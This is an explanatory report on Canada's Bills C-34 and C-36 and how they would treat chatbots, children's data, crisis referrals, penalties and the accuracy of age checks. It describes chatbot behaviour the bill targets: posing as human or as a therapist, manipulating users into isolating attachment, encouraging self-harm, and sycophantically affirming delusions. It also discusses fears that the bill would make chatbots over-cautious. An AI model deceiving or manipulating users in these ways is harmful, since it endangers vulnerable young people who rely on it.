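When Miller introduced Bill C-34, reporters asked why its minimum age of 16 for some social media accounts did not extend to chatbots. He gave three reasons, which Global News reported.

He said that chatbots were "very much an evolving playing field". This is a reasonable argument against fixing details in an Act, because Parliament is slow to amend Acts and developers may change a chatbot several times a year. It is a less convincing argument against an age limit in particular, because the bill regulates chatbots in other ways, and those rules will also have to work as chatbots change.

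Miller also said that chatbots could be "very damaging towards kids" but needed more study. He contrasted them with social media, where he said "decades" of research showed harm to young people. The evidence on chatbots is thin, and little of it can establish cause and effect, but the shortage of research is not evidence that they are safe.

Miller's remaining reason was that chatbots can be useful in education. This is his best argument against a limit on every chatbot, since far more teenagers use them for schoolwork than for emotional support. It is much weaker against a limit on companion chatbots, which few pupils need for schoolwork. Parliament could set a minimum age for those alone, and Miller didn't explain in his reported answer why he hadn't proposed that.

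He said the government would keep watching chatbots closely and had judged an age limit inappropriate only "at this time".

The decision also fits the events that had brought chatbots into the bill. In the Grok and Tumbler Ridge scandals, companies had failed to prevent abuse or to act on a warning. Both were reasons to put duties on companies, but an age limit would have solved neither problem. The earlier lawsuits over teenagers' deaths, which had prompted Solomon's remark in October, were a much better argument for an age limit. Miller didn't give this as a reason for the decision, and it may not have influenced him.

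### Does Solomon's privacy bill contain an age limit?

Solomon introduced Bill C-36, the bill he had been talking about in October, on 15 June. It would enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act, which would replace the privacy rules for businesses in the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), which are more than 25 years old.

Bill C-36 does not appear to restrict children's access to chatbots. A Government of Canada (2026) backgrounder lists the bill's main measures and promises a "particular focus on children's personal information", but mentions no minimum age for any service. Fasken's *Bill C-36* (2026), a law firm's detailed account of the bill, does not mention one either. According to Fasken, Miller's bill deals with chatbots, while Solomon's covers privacy and automated decisions.

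The justice department's statement on constitutional rights is further evidence. A law that kept teenagers off chatbots would limit what they could read and write, so the department would be expected to address it under freedom of expression. Under that heading, the statement covers only businesses' commercial expression and the openness of hearings. The department cautions that such statements are not exhaustive, but omitting a ban on millions of potential users would be strange.

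The bill defines a child as anyone under 18 and gives children's information stronger protection, but the definition doesn't determine who may open an account. Neither the backgrounder nor the law firms' summaries mention a rule requiring parental permission for children to use a chatbot.

The chatbot debate influenced the bill's provisions on children less than the bill's timing suggests. Its failed predecessor, Bill C-27, already treated minors' information as sensitive, as DLA Piper's *Canada tables Bill C-36* (2026) notes. Some of the new bill's additions come from amendments a Commons committee made to Bill C-27 before Solomon became a minister.

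### What would it change for a child who uses a chatbot?

The bill would affect what a company could do with a fourteen-year-old's messages to a companion chatbot, such as those about her eating or her parents, but it would not control the chatbot's answers.

Under the bill, all of a child's personal information would count as sensitive, whatever it was about. Gowling WLG explains that this status affects how securely a company must store the information, how long it may keep it and whether it needs express consent to use it. The practical change may be modest, since most of the information on the bill's list of sensitive types would already count as sensitive under PIPEDA, according to Fasken. But a company could no longer argue that a child's chat about homework was too ordinary to need special care.

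The company would not need her consent to use her messages to produce replies, because that use is necessary to provide a service she has asked for, as long as a reasonable person would expect it. It could not rely on this exception if its purpose was to influence her behaviour or decisions. Gowling WLG reads this as requiring express consent for targeted advertising, personalised prices and "behavioural nudging".

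That restriction could matter a great deal for companion chatbots. The company would arguably be influencing her behaviour if it used what she had said about being lonely to write a notification that drew her back in the evening, but probably not if the chatbot merely remembered the boy's name. The line between these cases is unclear. The privacy lawyer David Fraser, in *Canada's proposed new privacy law* (2026), asks whether influence includes search rankings or the choice of the next video, and predicts substantial debate over such questions.

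Where the company did need consent, it would have to explain in plain language:

- why it wanted the information;
- how it would collect, use or disclose it;
- what consequences were reasonably foreseeable;
- exactly what type of information was involved;
- who else might receive it.

A fourteen-year-old might tap "agree" without reading any of this. The bill would partly address that by allowing companies to use personal information only for purposes a reasonable person would consider appropriate, even if the user had consented. The regulator would also have to consider the best interests of children when using its powers. It could conceivably decide that it is never appropriate for a company to collect a child's side of a sexual role-play. That would be closer to an age restriction than anything else in the bill, but it depends on a broad reading of general wording, which the courts might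 reject.

A company that wanted to train its next model on a child's conversations might claim a "legitimate interest", which is an exception to the consent requirement. It would first have to assess the effects on privacy and reduce any harm it found. It would also have to show that its interest outweighed the remaining harm and that a reasonable person would expect the use. The exception doesn't exclude children, but a company should find this hard to show for things a child told a chatbot in confidence.

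Under the bill, personal information also includes what a company infers about someone, such as when it uses software to infer from a user's messages that she is depressed or about fourteen. PIPEDA refers only to "information about an identifiable individual", which leaves more room to argue about whether inferences count.

All of this assumes the company knows she is a child. It could find out through some form of age assurance, or avoid asking by giving every user the protection due to a child. The bill may therefore encourage age checks without requiring them. It would also make some checks more demanding to run, because its list of sensitive information also includes biometric information that can uniquely identify a person, such as some face scans.

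A Canadian company that built a homework helper on an American model would also have to assess the privacy risks, and take steps to reduce them, before sending pupils' messages out of the country.

### Could she have her conversations deleted?

PIPEDA implies a right to have personal information deleted, because a person can withdraw consent and a company may keep information only for as long as it reasonably needs it. Bill C-36 would state the right directly, subject to exceptions. A company could refuse some adults' requests on the ground that deletion would damage the accuracy or integrity of its service, but Fasken notes that it could not refuse a child's request for that reason.

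The right has limits that a teenager might not expect. Instead of deleting her conversations, the company could anonymise them and keep the altered text. Anonymising means permanently altering the conversations so that there is no reasonably foreseeable risk of anyone identifying her. Information that a company has only "de-identified", by removing direct identifiers such as her name, would still be subject to the Act but exempt from deletion requests. If the company had already trained a model on her messages, deleting them would not undo the training.

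Gowling WLG notes that Solomon has presented this right as a way to fight deepfakes, but Fraser doubts that it would work for all of them. The Act mainly covers businesses, so a girl could ask a commercial website to delete a fake image of her, but she would probably have no claim under it against the classmate who made the image for fun.

Other bills may help her more. Miller's bill would require social media companies to remove intimate images shared without consent, and the justice bill would make some deepfakes criminal. The government's response to a scandal like the one over Grok is spread over three bills, and none of them depends on the chatbot user's age.

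### Who would enforce the privacy bill?

The Privacy Commissioner of Canada now investigates complaints against businesses but cannot fine them or order them to comply. Bill C-36 would give the job to the Digital Safety Commission of Canada, which Miller's bill would create, and rename it the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission of Canada. Cabinet would appoint the commission's five full-time members. One of them, the Privacy and Consumer Data Commissioner, would handle complaints about personal information.

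That member could investigate a complaint from the fourteen-year-old, or start a case without one. If the company had broken the law, the member could issue a notice proposing an order and a penalty. A company that did nothing would be treated as having admitted the breach. One that objected could ask the full Commission to review the notice, then appeal to the Federal Court.

Officials told reporters that they wanted Canadians to have a single regulator for issues such as children's safety and data, according to iNFOnews. This has some merit for chatbots, because the same conversations may show both that a chatbot encouraged self-harm and that the company exploited what a child had confided, and one body could investigate both. The Government of Canada (2026) also named age assurance as an issue under both laws.

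Many privacy experts dislike the plan. The current privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, is an officer of Parliament, independent of the government, whereas the new Commission would report through a minister. *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* (Geist, 2026) calls the change the bill's biggest mistake, partly because the new regulator will take years to set up and will have too much else to do. Solomon replied, according to CFJC Today, that Dufresne himself had called for a regulator with the power to investigate, enforce and penalise. Dufresne praised the bill overall, including its recognition of children's best interests.

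For most breaches, the Commission could impose a penalty of up to $10 million or 3% of a company's global revenue, whichever is greater. The government has advertised a larger figure, $25 million or 5% of global revenue, but that is the maximum fine after a prosecution for the most serious offences. Gowling WLG's examples of these offences are knowingly defying an order of the Commission, failing to report a data breach, and working out the identity of people in de-identified data. A company that mishandled a child's conversations would normally face the lower penalty first, and would risk the higher one if it then ignored an order to stop.

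Families could also sue for damages once the regulator or a court had found a breach, and would have two years to do so. Fraser thinks the wording would let anyone affected sue, including people who had made no complaint. But the breach would have to concern personal information, so parents suing because a chatbot had encouraged their son to harm himself would still need another legal basis.

### Where is the bill now?

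The bill passed first reading on the day Solomon introduced it, and Parliament rose for the summer three days later. Over the summer, the Parliament of Canada's *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026) listed it as "at second reading", which meant that second reading came next and members had not yet debated it. In late October, Geist included privacy reform among the digital subjects under debate in Parliament. The bill had not become law by early December.

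Fasken and DLA Piper both note that Bill C-36 can't take effect until Miller's Bill C-34 has passed and the Commission exists. Miller said in June that the Commission should be running in 18 months, while Geist expects no substantive privacy reform before 2030.

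## What would Bill C-34 require of chatbot companies, and does it set an age limit?

Bill C-34 sets no minimum age for chatbots. Among other duties, it would require companies that run the larger or riskier ones to build in whatever protections for children the new Digital Safety Commission of Canada prescribes. Those protections could limit what a chatbot does for a fourteen-year-old, but under the bill's wording they probably could not bar her from chatbots altogether.

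The duties would be part of a new Digital Safety Act. The text Miller introduced in June, the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), was still current in early December because the heritage committee had not yet started on amendments.

### Which chatbots would it cover?

The bill applies to a "chatbot service", meaning an AI system that meets all five of these conditions:

1. It communicates over the internet.
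2. People in Canada can reach it through a public website or application.
3. It converses in ordinary language, with human-like replies that adapt to what the user puts in.
4. Someone could use it, over several exchanges or sessions, "to simulate a sustained human-like relationship", such as a friendship, a romance or therapy.
5. Its developer or operator has not fully determined its replies in advance.

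Most of the difficult cases will depend on the condition about relationships. That condition is based on how people could use a system, regardless of the purpose the company sells it for.

A companion app such as Character.AI clearly meets the definition. A general assistant such as ChatGPT very likely does too, since a user can talk to it every night as they would to a friend. In *Everything All At Once*, Geist likewise concludes that the definition would cover every general assistant that remembers earlier sessions.

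An AI feature inside a search engine is harder to classify. A short summary above the results that users cannot reply to is not a conversation, so it falls outside the definition. A chat mode that answers follow-up questions would qualify if a user could keep up a relationship with it. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) lists search results among the bill's exclusions. In the bill's text, however, that exclusion applies only to "online services", a separate category for other websites and apps, so it would not exempt a chatbot next to a search box.

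The bill might or might not cover a homework tool. The tool may fall outside the bill if a school runs it on a closed system that the public can't access, or if it can only mark algebra and so can't simulate a friendship. But a tutor built on a general-purpose model can chat about other things unless its developer suppresses that ability, and even then a pupil may get it to talk about her parents' divorce. Cabinet could exempt AI systems that "exclusively" serve a purpose named in regulations. Tutoring would be an obvious candidate, but a tutor that also comforts pupils might not qualify.

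### How would a chatbot become a regulated service?

A chatbot that fits the definition would have duties only if it became a regulated service. Cabinet would set a "significant number of users", and every chatbot at or above that number would be regulated automatically. Cabinet could also designate a smaller chatbot by name if satisfied that it posed a significant risk of harm to people in Canada.

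The designation power matters for companion apps because some may be risky even with few users. Cabinet could also sort chatbots into types with different thresholds, so a companion app might come under the Act with far fewer users than a general assistant. Cabinet has not published any thresholds. Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* says nobody will know the Act's precise scope until draft regulations circulate.

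The bill exempts private messaging on social media, but not conversations with chatbots. Those conversations are usually private, so exempting them would leave little to regulate.

### Harmful content

The company behind a regulated chatbot would have a duty to act responsibly. Part of this is to take measures "adequate to mitigate the risk" that the chatbot will communicate harmful content to a user. The bill lists seven categories:

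- nude or sexual images shared without the consent of the person shown, including realistic deepfakes;
- material that sexually victimizes children or revictimizes survivors;
- material that could lead children to harm themselves;
- bullying of children;
- material that stirs up hatred;
- incitement to violence;
- terrorist or violent extremist material.

The government carried these categories over from the failed Online Harms Act, which dealt with social media, and some fit chatbots better than others. The deepfake category would cover the images people made with Grok if viewers would likely mistake them for real recordings. The self-harm category includes advocating disordered eating, so it could apply to a chatbot that coached a twelve-year-old through a starvation diet. The bullying category fits less well because its definition requires someone to communicate the content in order to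 threaten, intimidate or humiliate a child. Bad medical advice and encouragement of delusions are not on the list.

A company would have to reduce the risk, not eliminate it. One terrible reply would not automatically be a breach, although it might be good evidence that the company's measures were inadequate.

### Conversations about suicide or violence

If a user expressed suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm or do something that could kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation immediately. It would then have to direct the user to a crisis service that suited the situation, was available at that moment and let the user interact with a human.

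The duty still applies in long conversations, where OpenAI's safeguards can weaken. OpenAI says ChatGPT repeatedly advised Adam Raine to seek help, but this might not have satisfied the duty, because a line of advice inside an otherwise ordinary reply would probably not count as an interruption.

The bill would require a referral even for users who already distrust helplines, as Kristie Carrier's daughter Alice did, according to Carrier's lawsuit. Carrier is asking the court to impose "hard stops" on conversations about self-harm, according to The Canadian Press. That goes further than the bill, which would let a chatbot resume the conversation after interrupting it.

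Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the advocacy group Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, also wants more. He told the agency that chatbots should have to recognise signs of distress, point the user to help and end the conversation. The bill's duty begins only when a user expresses one of the listed thoughts or intentions, so it might miss a teenager who has stopped eating and sleeping but hasn't mentioned suicide. The Commission could require further measures by regulation, perhaps including ending the conversation. That would stop the chatbot from making things worse, but it could also cut off a teenager who was talking to nobody else, so it's hard to say whether it would be safer.

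Tessari L'Allié still called the bill an important first step and thought such rules would probably have saved many lives if they had been in force. That depends on users following the referral, and some will not.

The rule also creates a risk of false alarms. An automated filter may flag a student who asks why Juliet kills herself, even though the student has not expressed suicidal thoughts. A company could face a penalty for missing a real crisis and risks less by interrupting a student's essay work, so it will probably set its filter to interrupt too often.

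Threats against other people would trigger the same duty, but the bill would not require a company to call the police. The Commission would have to issue guidelines on when companies should notify the RCMP, the federal police force. Companies would have to disclose any criteria of their own and how often they had notified the police. A ministerial review, due to start within three years, would recommend whether to make reporting compulsory. Geist supports this approach because he thinks compulsory reporting would encourage companies to spy on their users.

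### Manipulation and impersonation

A company would also have to reduce the risk of four kinds of behaviour by the chatbot itself:

- posing as a human being in a way likely to mislead the user, or otherwise deceiving the user about being an AI system;
- posing as a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional and giving advice, based on that deception, that a user could reasonably be expected to rely on;
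- using "manipulative engagement techniques" to encourage an emotional attachment in a way that may lead the user to "withdraw socially or disconnect from reality";
- encouraging self-harm, suicide or acts that could cause death or serious injury.

These rules match the allegations in the lawsuits more closely than the content categories do. Megan Garcia alleged that Character.AI had presented its chatbot to her son as a psychotherapist. But each rule is narrower than it first appears. The rule on posing as a professional, for example, would not cover a chatbot that said it was AI and then gave a child dangerous advice about her medication.

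The rule on attachment applies only when several conditions are all met. A companion that is friendly and remembers a user's birthday would probably be acceptable, but one that pleads with her not to log off or tells her that her friends don't understand her probably would not. Many real products will fall between these two examples, and the bill doesn't define "manipulative".

### Protections for children

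The duty to protect children would apply to every regulated service, including chatbots. Companies would have to build in the child-protection features required by the Commission's regulations, which could cover account options for children, parental controls and "other age-appropriate design features". The Commission might, for example, require companies to turn off romantic role-play for users under 18, whom the bill treats as children. Before making regulations, the Commission would have to consult the Privacy Commissioner and publish a draft for comment.

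The bill does require age checks in one situation. If a company had reasonable grounds to suspect that its chatbot gave access to pornographic content, it would have to use age verification or age estimation to reduce the risk of exposing anyone under 18 to that content. The company would have to make sure the checks were effective and destroy the personal information collected for them once they were complete. Geist warns that this requirement could extend age bans to chatbots.

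This requirement is fairly narrow because the bill defines pornographic content as a visual representation. A chatbot that generates explicit images could trigger it, but one that only writes sexual stories could not. This matters because sexual role-play of the kind Garcia alleges can be entirely written. Some written role-play would still count as harmful content, which includes certain sexual writing about children. But if a fifteen-year-old pretended to be an adult in the story, neither rule would clearly apply. The Commission could close this gap through its child-protection features.

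A company might not have to check everyone's age even where the rule applied. It could perhaps require age checks only for its image generator, or block explicit images for all users.

### What would companies have to disclose?

Each company would have to submit a digital safety plan to the Commission for every regulated chatbot. The plan would describe the risks the company had identified, its measures against them and how well it thought those measures worked. It would also have to summarise any research the company had done on harm from its chatbot, including harm from design features. The company would have to publish the plan, but could leave out trade secrets and confidential technical information.

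The plans could provide some of the evidence missing from the debate about children and chatbots, but chatbot companies would have to report only how many times users had flagged something, while social media companies would have to report how much harmful content was on their services. Flags are also a weak measure of harm in chatbot conversations. A stranger can flag a dangerous social media post, but usually only the user can flag a private chatbot conversation, and a teenager who is enjoying a harmful one has little reason to.

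Researchers would also have limited access to data. The Commission could accredit outside organisations and order companies to share data with them, but only data listed in an inventory attached to the plan. For chatbots, the inventory excludes the content of conversations, so researchers might learn how many complaints a company had received but not what its chatbot had said.

### The minimum age for social media

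For social media, by contrast, section 27 would require companies to use age verification or age estimation to keep people under 16 from holding accounts on services that cabinet names, individually or by class. The age limit would not apply to any service until cabinet named one.

The Commission could exempt a service that provided "adequate safeguards" for children. Brendan Hanley, a Liberal MP, described this to the House as an "earned exemption model". Geist objects that the bill gives no criteria for earning an exemption. Cabinet could set criteria by regulation but would not have to.

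An exemption would lift only the age limit of 16. A service with pornography would still have to check that its viewers were adults. This is probably why *Ottawa moves to bar kids under 16 from social media*, a Canadian Press story republished by FIPA, states that platforms with adult content could not obtain an exemption.

None of this would apply directly to a chatbot company. But a fourteen-year-old who lost her social media account could also lose access to any chatbot that required that account to log in. Meta seems to expect its chatbot safeguards to help its case for an exemption. According to CFJC Today, the company called social media bans "counterproductive" but welcomed the government's apparent recognition of services that protect teenagers well enough. It also mentioned its own safeguards for "teens' conversations with AIs".

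### Could regulations set a minimum age for chatbots?

The government's summaries do not make clear whether a minimum age could apply to chatbots. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* says that regulated services, which include chatbots, will have to protect younger users and that this "can include minimum age restrictions for accounts", but it gives 16 as the intended age for social media. The government's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* mentions a minimum age only for certain social media services, as does Canadian Heritage's *Question Period Note* (2026), which briefed Miller for questions in the House.

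A court would give the words of the Act far more weight than a summary, and its wording arguably allows a minimum age. The Commission's power over child-protection features is open-ended, because the listed examples follow the word "including". The Commission could also require any measures that reduce the risk of harmful content or behaviour. Keeping children off a chatbot would reduce the risk that it would talk a child into self-harm.

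The argument against is stronger. A company must "integrate" design features into its service, which suggests changing the service for children who use it. Two of the bill's examples, account options for children and parental controls, make little sense if children can't have accounts.

A regulation barring under-16s from every regulated chatbot would probably exceed the Commission's powers, partly because of how the bill is structured. The bill sets a minimum age for social media in a separate section, with its own exemption, privacy conditions and review after three years. The Commission's power over design features covers both social media and chatbots. If that power already allowed it to exclude everyone under 16, the social media section would be largely unnecessary, and courts usually assume that Parliament includes a provision for a reason.

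A narrower regulation could come close to an age limit. The Commission could probably require companies to disable romantic role-play for everyone under 18. OpenAI could comply and keep ChatGPT's younger users, but a company whose app offered only simulated partners would have to turn minors away. A rule requiring a parent's approval before a child could open an account might also be allowed as a parental control. Companies would need to know which users were children to apply either rule, so these rules could lead to age checks even without a minimum age.

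Cabinet could not solve the problem by naming ChatGPT under section 27, because that section covers only services whose primary purpose is communication among users. The safest way for MPs to set a minimum age for chatbots is to write it into the bill. If they don't want one, they could state that design features do not include a ban on accounts.

### How large are the penalties?

The Commission could impose an administrative penalty, without a criminal trial, on a company that breached one of these duties. The maximum would be $10 million or 3% of the corporate group's global revenue in the previous financial year, whichever is greater. For a small chatbot company owned by a large technology company, the 3% would therefore be calculated on the whole group's revenue.

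Criminal fines are higher but apply to different conduct, such as defying an order of the Commission, obstructing it or giving it false information. Weak safeguards alone would not be an offence, but refusing the Commission's order to improve them would be. On the more serious of the two prosecution routes, the maximum fine is $20 million or 5% of global revenue, whichever is greater.

| Group's annual revenue | 3% of revenue | Maximum administrative penalty | 5% of revenue | Maximum criminal fine |
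|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $300 million | $300 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| $100 million | $3 million | $10 million | $5 million | $20 million |

The percentage determines the maximum administrative penalty once revenue passes about $333 million. Below that, the fixed amount of $10 million is higher, so the maximum penalty is a larger share of revenue for a smaller company. For a company with $100 million in revenue, it is a tenth.

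Each day a violation continued would count as a separate violation, so ten days could in theory cost the larger company $3 billion. Actual penalties would probably be much lower, because the Commission would have to consider the company's ability to pay and the penalty's purpose, which is to secure compliance, not to punish. A company could also escape liability by showing that it exercised due diligence to prevent the violation. The maximum percentage for administrative penalties is half the 6% in the failed Online Harms Act, according to Geist, who suspects that the government wanted to avoid another trade dispute with the United States.

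A parent could send the Commission evidence about a chatbot's behaviour, but the bill would not oblige the Commission to investigate it or reply. The formal complaint process, in which the Commission has to assess each complaint, covers only certain sexual content on social media.

### Is the definition too broad or too narrow?

Geist finds the chatbot duties reasonable but objects to how many products they could cover. He argues that, under the bill's definition, whether a product counts as a companion or a productivity tool depends on regulations that do not yet exist.

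The government appears to have intended a broad definition. Its briefing materials, as quoted in the story that FIPA copied, describe the target as "public-facing conversational chatbots that can mimic human-like relationships". A broad definition makes sense because Adam Raine and Alice Carrier were both using ChatGPT, which is not sold as a companion. But a company with a harmless tool may have to wait for cabinet to exempt it, or argue that its product can't simulate a relationship.

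*The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem*, a blog post by arcanistzed, argues instead that the definition may be too narrow. The definition requires a website or application, so it may not cover a talking plush toy or a learning robot, even though a six-year-old could become attached to one. Some toys may qualify if they work through a phone app. Parliament could easily remove the doubt by adding devices to the definition.

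### Would vague duties make chatbots too cautious?

The Justice Centre (2026), a legal advocacy group, argues that the bill's vague duties will encourage companies to censor too much. *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, by the group's vice-president, Neilson, predicts that companies will monitor users more closely, choose more cautious models or leave Canada. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association (CCLA) supports greater accountability for technology companies but calls for clear, targeted rules instead of the bill's broad obligations.

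The government says in its highlights of the bill that the Act would not require anything that unreasonably or disproportionately limits users' expression. The bill includes that safeguard for age checks and for social media companies' duty to reduce harmful content, but not in the chatbot sections on harmful content, crises and harmful behaviour. The Commission would have to consider freedom of expression when writing regulations, but a company deciding how to train its chatbot would not have the same explicit protection against having to restrict expression too much.

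The blogger also found that the bill lists factors the Commission would have to consider when judging a social media company's measures against harmful content, but gives no such list for chatbots. The social media factors are how effective the measures are, the size of the service and what the company can afford. The omission matters most for small companies that build their products on another developer's model. They can change the instructions and filters but probably can't retrain the model, so they have less control over what it does. The blogger suggests adding a list for chatbots that includes this lack of control and the risk of interrupting harmless conversations.

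This criticism is probably the easiest to fix, because much of the wording already exists elsewhere in the bill. The due diligence defence gives companies some protection in the meantime, but they would rather know what the Commission expects before they have to use it.

### Does the bill deal with sycophancy?

Kevin Leyton-Brown told The Canadian Press that Ottawa would have to go further to address chatbots' tendency to please their users. The bill does not mention that tendency. A chatbot that encouraged suicide would breach a specific rule, but one that agreed with a teenager's belief that strangers were following her might not, unless it also manipulated her into an emotional attachment.

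The Commission could add sycophancy to the list of harmful behaviours by regulation, but the term would be hard to define. A chatbot should agree with a user who is right, and nervous students often need encouragement. A workable rule might focus on particular failures that a regulator could test for, such as affirming a delusion or a plan to stop taking medication.

Leyton-Brown was more worried about attachment in general. He thought regulators and companies might be able to deal with encouragement of self-harm, but that society still had to think carefully about people forming what feel like real relationships with a company's software. The bill covers only manipulation that may lead to isolation or a loss of contact with reality, and doesn't try to prevent the relationships themselves. Even this manipulation could be hard to detect. The blogger points out that a company may have to look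 at a user's relationship with the chatbot over many conversations, which would mean analysing more of what a lonely teenager had confided.

The government's reported reply addressed neither point. When asked whether the bill could have prevented deaths like Alice Carrier's, the federal science department declined to comment on a matter before the courts and said the government was committed to appropriate safeguards.

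### How much does the bill leave to regulations?

Gowling WLG counts at least 31 subjects on which the Commission could make regulations and at least 19 decisions left to cabinet. For chatbots, the details still to be set include how many users would bring a company under the Act, which purposes would exempt it, and all the child-protection features. Until at least two other members join the chairperson, the chairperson could exercise all the Commission's powers alone, so one appointee might write the first rules.

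The Commission would have to publish its proposed regulations and let the public comment (Torys, *Bill C-34*, 2026), which offers some protection against hasty rules. In the October debate, one government MP defended the approach by claiming that a bill that settled every issue would run to 1,500 pages, which Geist finds implausible.

The MP has a point that technical safeguards written into the bill would soon be out of date, but some of the missing details are basic decisions about who has to obey the law. Parliament could state in one sentence that every companion chatbot open to children is a regulated service, whatever its size.

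Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, told the heritage committee that the bill should name subjects every safety plan has to address, including addictive design and "interactive safeguards", and leave the details for later. Her proposal came up mainly in connection with social media, but both subjects are at least as relevant to chatbots. Miller said he was open to amendments but, according to MediaPolicy.ca, did not say whether he would accept this one.

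## How can a chatbot company tell how old a user is, and how often is it wrong?

A chatbot company can ask users their age, check a document, estimate age from a face, infer it from conversations, or use age information already held by a phone or app store. A document can show whether a user is 15 or 16, but many teenagers have no suitable document. The other methods are much less reliable for users so close to the age limit. When testers in Australia tried face estimation with a limit of 16, the systems let through 73% of the 15-year-olds.

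### Asking the user

The simplest method is self-declaration, in which the user types a date of birth or ticks a box. Its main advantage is that the company collects almost no new information. It fails if a child lies, and a child who is refused can often try again with an earlier birth year.

Many children under 13 already use chatbots whose terms set a minimum age of 13. In guidance for websites, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Assessing whether and how to use age assurance* does not count an unenforced age rule as evidence of who uses a service. Asking users their age still helps, because some children answer honestly and the company can then protect them.

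### Checking a document

For age verification, a user typically photographs a passport or driver's licence. Software reads the date of birth and looks for signs of forgery. The user may then take a selfie, which the software compares with the photo on the document to stop a child from using a parent's licence. A specialist firm often does this work and sends the chatbot company a yes or no on whether the user is old enough. A bank or mobile phone company can sometimes confirm a customer's age instead.

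A genuine document gives an exact date of birth, so errors come from forged or borrowed documents and from people who have no documents. A 16-year-old who doesn't drive or travel may have no document with both a photo and a date of birth. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Designing age assurance to be privacy-protective* says homeless people and newcomers are also less likely to have government documents, and warns that some systems don't recognise documents from Indigenous governments.

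Checking identity documents also collects the most sensitive data. The firm doing the check receives a name, a face and a document number, which a thief could use for years. In October 2025 the messaging service Discord said a breach at an outside contractor might have exposed the identity documents of about 70,000 users, some of whom had sent them in to appeal decisions about their age.

### Estimating age from a face

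Developers train a face estimation model on photographs of people whose ages they know. The model learns how features such as skin texture and bone structure vary with age. When a new user takes a selfie, the model estimates their age and the company compares the estimate with a cut-off. The system also has to check that the camera is capturing a live person, not a photograph or a deepfake.

The model can estimate a user's age from an image without identifying the user. The image may go to a specialist firm's server or stay on the user's phone. In Australia's trial, most firms said they deleted the image right after the estimate, which typically took 40 seconds or less.

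Estimating age from appearance is imprecise because people of the same age look different. The best systems in the trial were wrong by 1.3 to 1.5 years on average. That is accurate enough to tell a ten-year-old from a thirty-year-old, but not to reliably enforce a minimum age of 16, which requires telling apart pupils in the same classroom.

### How accurate is face estimation near 16?

The Australian trial covered more than 60 age assurance technologies from 48 companies, according to the Australian Government's *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings*. The detailed results for faces are in the Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025). The scheme, a British organisation that certifies age checks, tested the systems mostly on school pupils. With a limit of 16, six firms' systems together gave these results:

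| Actual age | Share the systems judged to be 16 or over | Share of decisions that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Under 13 | 25.2% | 25.2% |
| 13 | 38.3% | 38.3% |
| 14 | 59.4% | 59.4% |
| 15 | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| 16 | 86.1% | 13.9% |
| 17 | 91.3% | 8.7% |
| 18 | 97.6% | 2.4% |

The systems made far more errors by letting children through than by turning older teenagers away, probably because they tended to overestimate ages. The testers left out two firms whose systems did consistently badly at this age limit, and including them would have made the results even worse.

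The scheme's written conclusions are more favourable than its figures. In the text, it reports wrongful rejection rates of 8.5% for 16-year-olds and 2.6% for 17-year-olds, both well below those in its own table. It also claims that systems almost never pass children two or three years under a limit, although this system passed a quarter of the under-13s. The figures are a better guide because they come with sample sizes, which the claim lacks.

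The Australian government concluded from the trial that age assurance was "practical and achievable". This is reasonable if a company combines methods, but the table is strong evidence against using a selfie alone to enforce a limit of exactly 16. The testers reached a similar conclusion and recommended a buffer. A company would accept a selfie alone only if it gave an estimated age of 19 or higher, and would require another check for anyone closer to the limit. Many 16- to 18-year-olds would then need to show a document.

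The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs larger tests. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, applied the software to about eleven million photographs from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. Most of their results concern an age limit of 18 with a cut-off of 25 or more. In the August 2025 update, which covers 33 algorithms, the share of 17-year-olds judged to be 25 or older ranged from about 2% for the best algorithm to 52% for the worst. A company's error rate therefore depends heavily on which supplier it chooses.

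NIST has also tested the software on children aged 13 to 16. In October 2024, an algorithm from the British firm Yoti had the lowest average error for that group, at 1.88 years, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans*. Its true positive rate for the group was only 57%. In results from May 2026, average errors were falling among the newest algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

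NIST's tests don't measure how easily teenagers can fool the software. Officials took many of the photographs under standard conditions, and NIST excluded disguises and cosmetics. A 14-year-old at home can use make-up or dimmer lighting, and can try again if the first attempt fails.

### Does it work equally well for everyone?

Most algorithms in NIST's tests were more likely to mistake girls than boys for adults, so age checks with this bias protect girls less. In the August 2025 update, Yoti's newest algorithm judged 5.6% of girls aged 14 to 17 to be 25 or older, compared with 0.8% of boys. Men may be wrongly rejected more often than women. In the May 2026 results, an algorithm from the firm Entrust wrongly rejected 12.8% of males and 6.0% of females.

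The Australian testers sorted people into three groups by skin tone. The average error was 2.55 years for the lightest group, 2.60 for the middle group and 3.01 for the darkest. The testers judged this gap acceptable under a rule of thumb from American employment law, which tolerates differences of up to about 20% between groups.

That rule is a weak test here because two groups can have the same average error even if the software guesses one too old and the other too young. Those mistakes have opposite effects at an age limit. The Guardian analysed the trial's data and found the software less accurate for people of Indigenous or south-east Asian background, as reported in Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial’s statement on bias called into question in data analysis*. The testers acknowledged that they had too few Indigenous participants to be sure.

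NIST compares people by region of birth, partly because software may react to many facial features besides skin tone. One algorithm from the firm Innovatrics classified 17% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa as 25 or older, but only about 2% of those born in Eastern Europe. Neither set of tests reports results for First Nations, Inuit or Métis people, so a Canadian regulator would need to commission its own tests.

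### What would the errors mean for a million users?

Suppose, as an invented example, that a chatbot has one million users, of whom 80,000 are under 16. An age check correctly flags 90% of the children and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It therefore catches 72,000 children and misses 8,000, but it also flags 46,000 of the 920,000 users who are 16 or older. Of the 118,000 users it flags, 39% are flagged by mistake.

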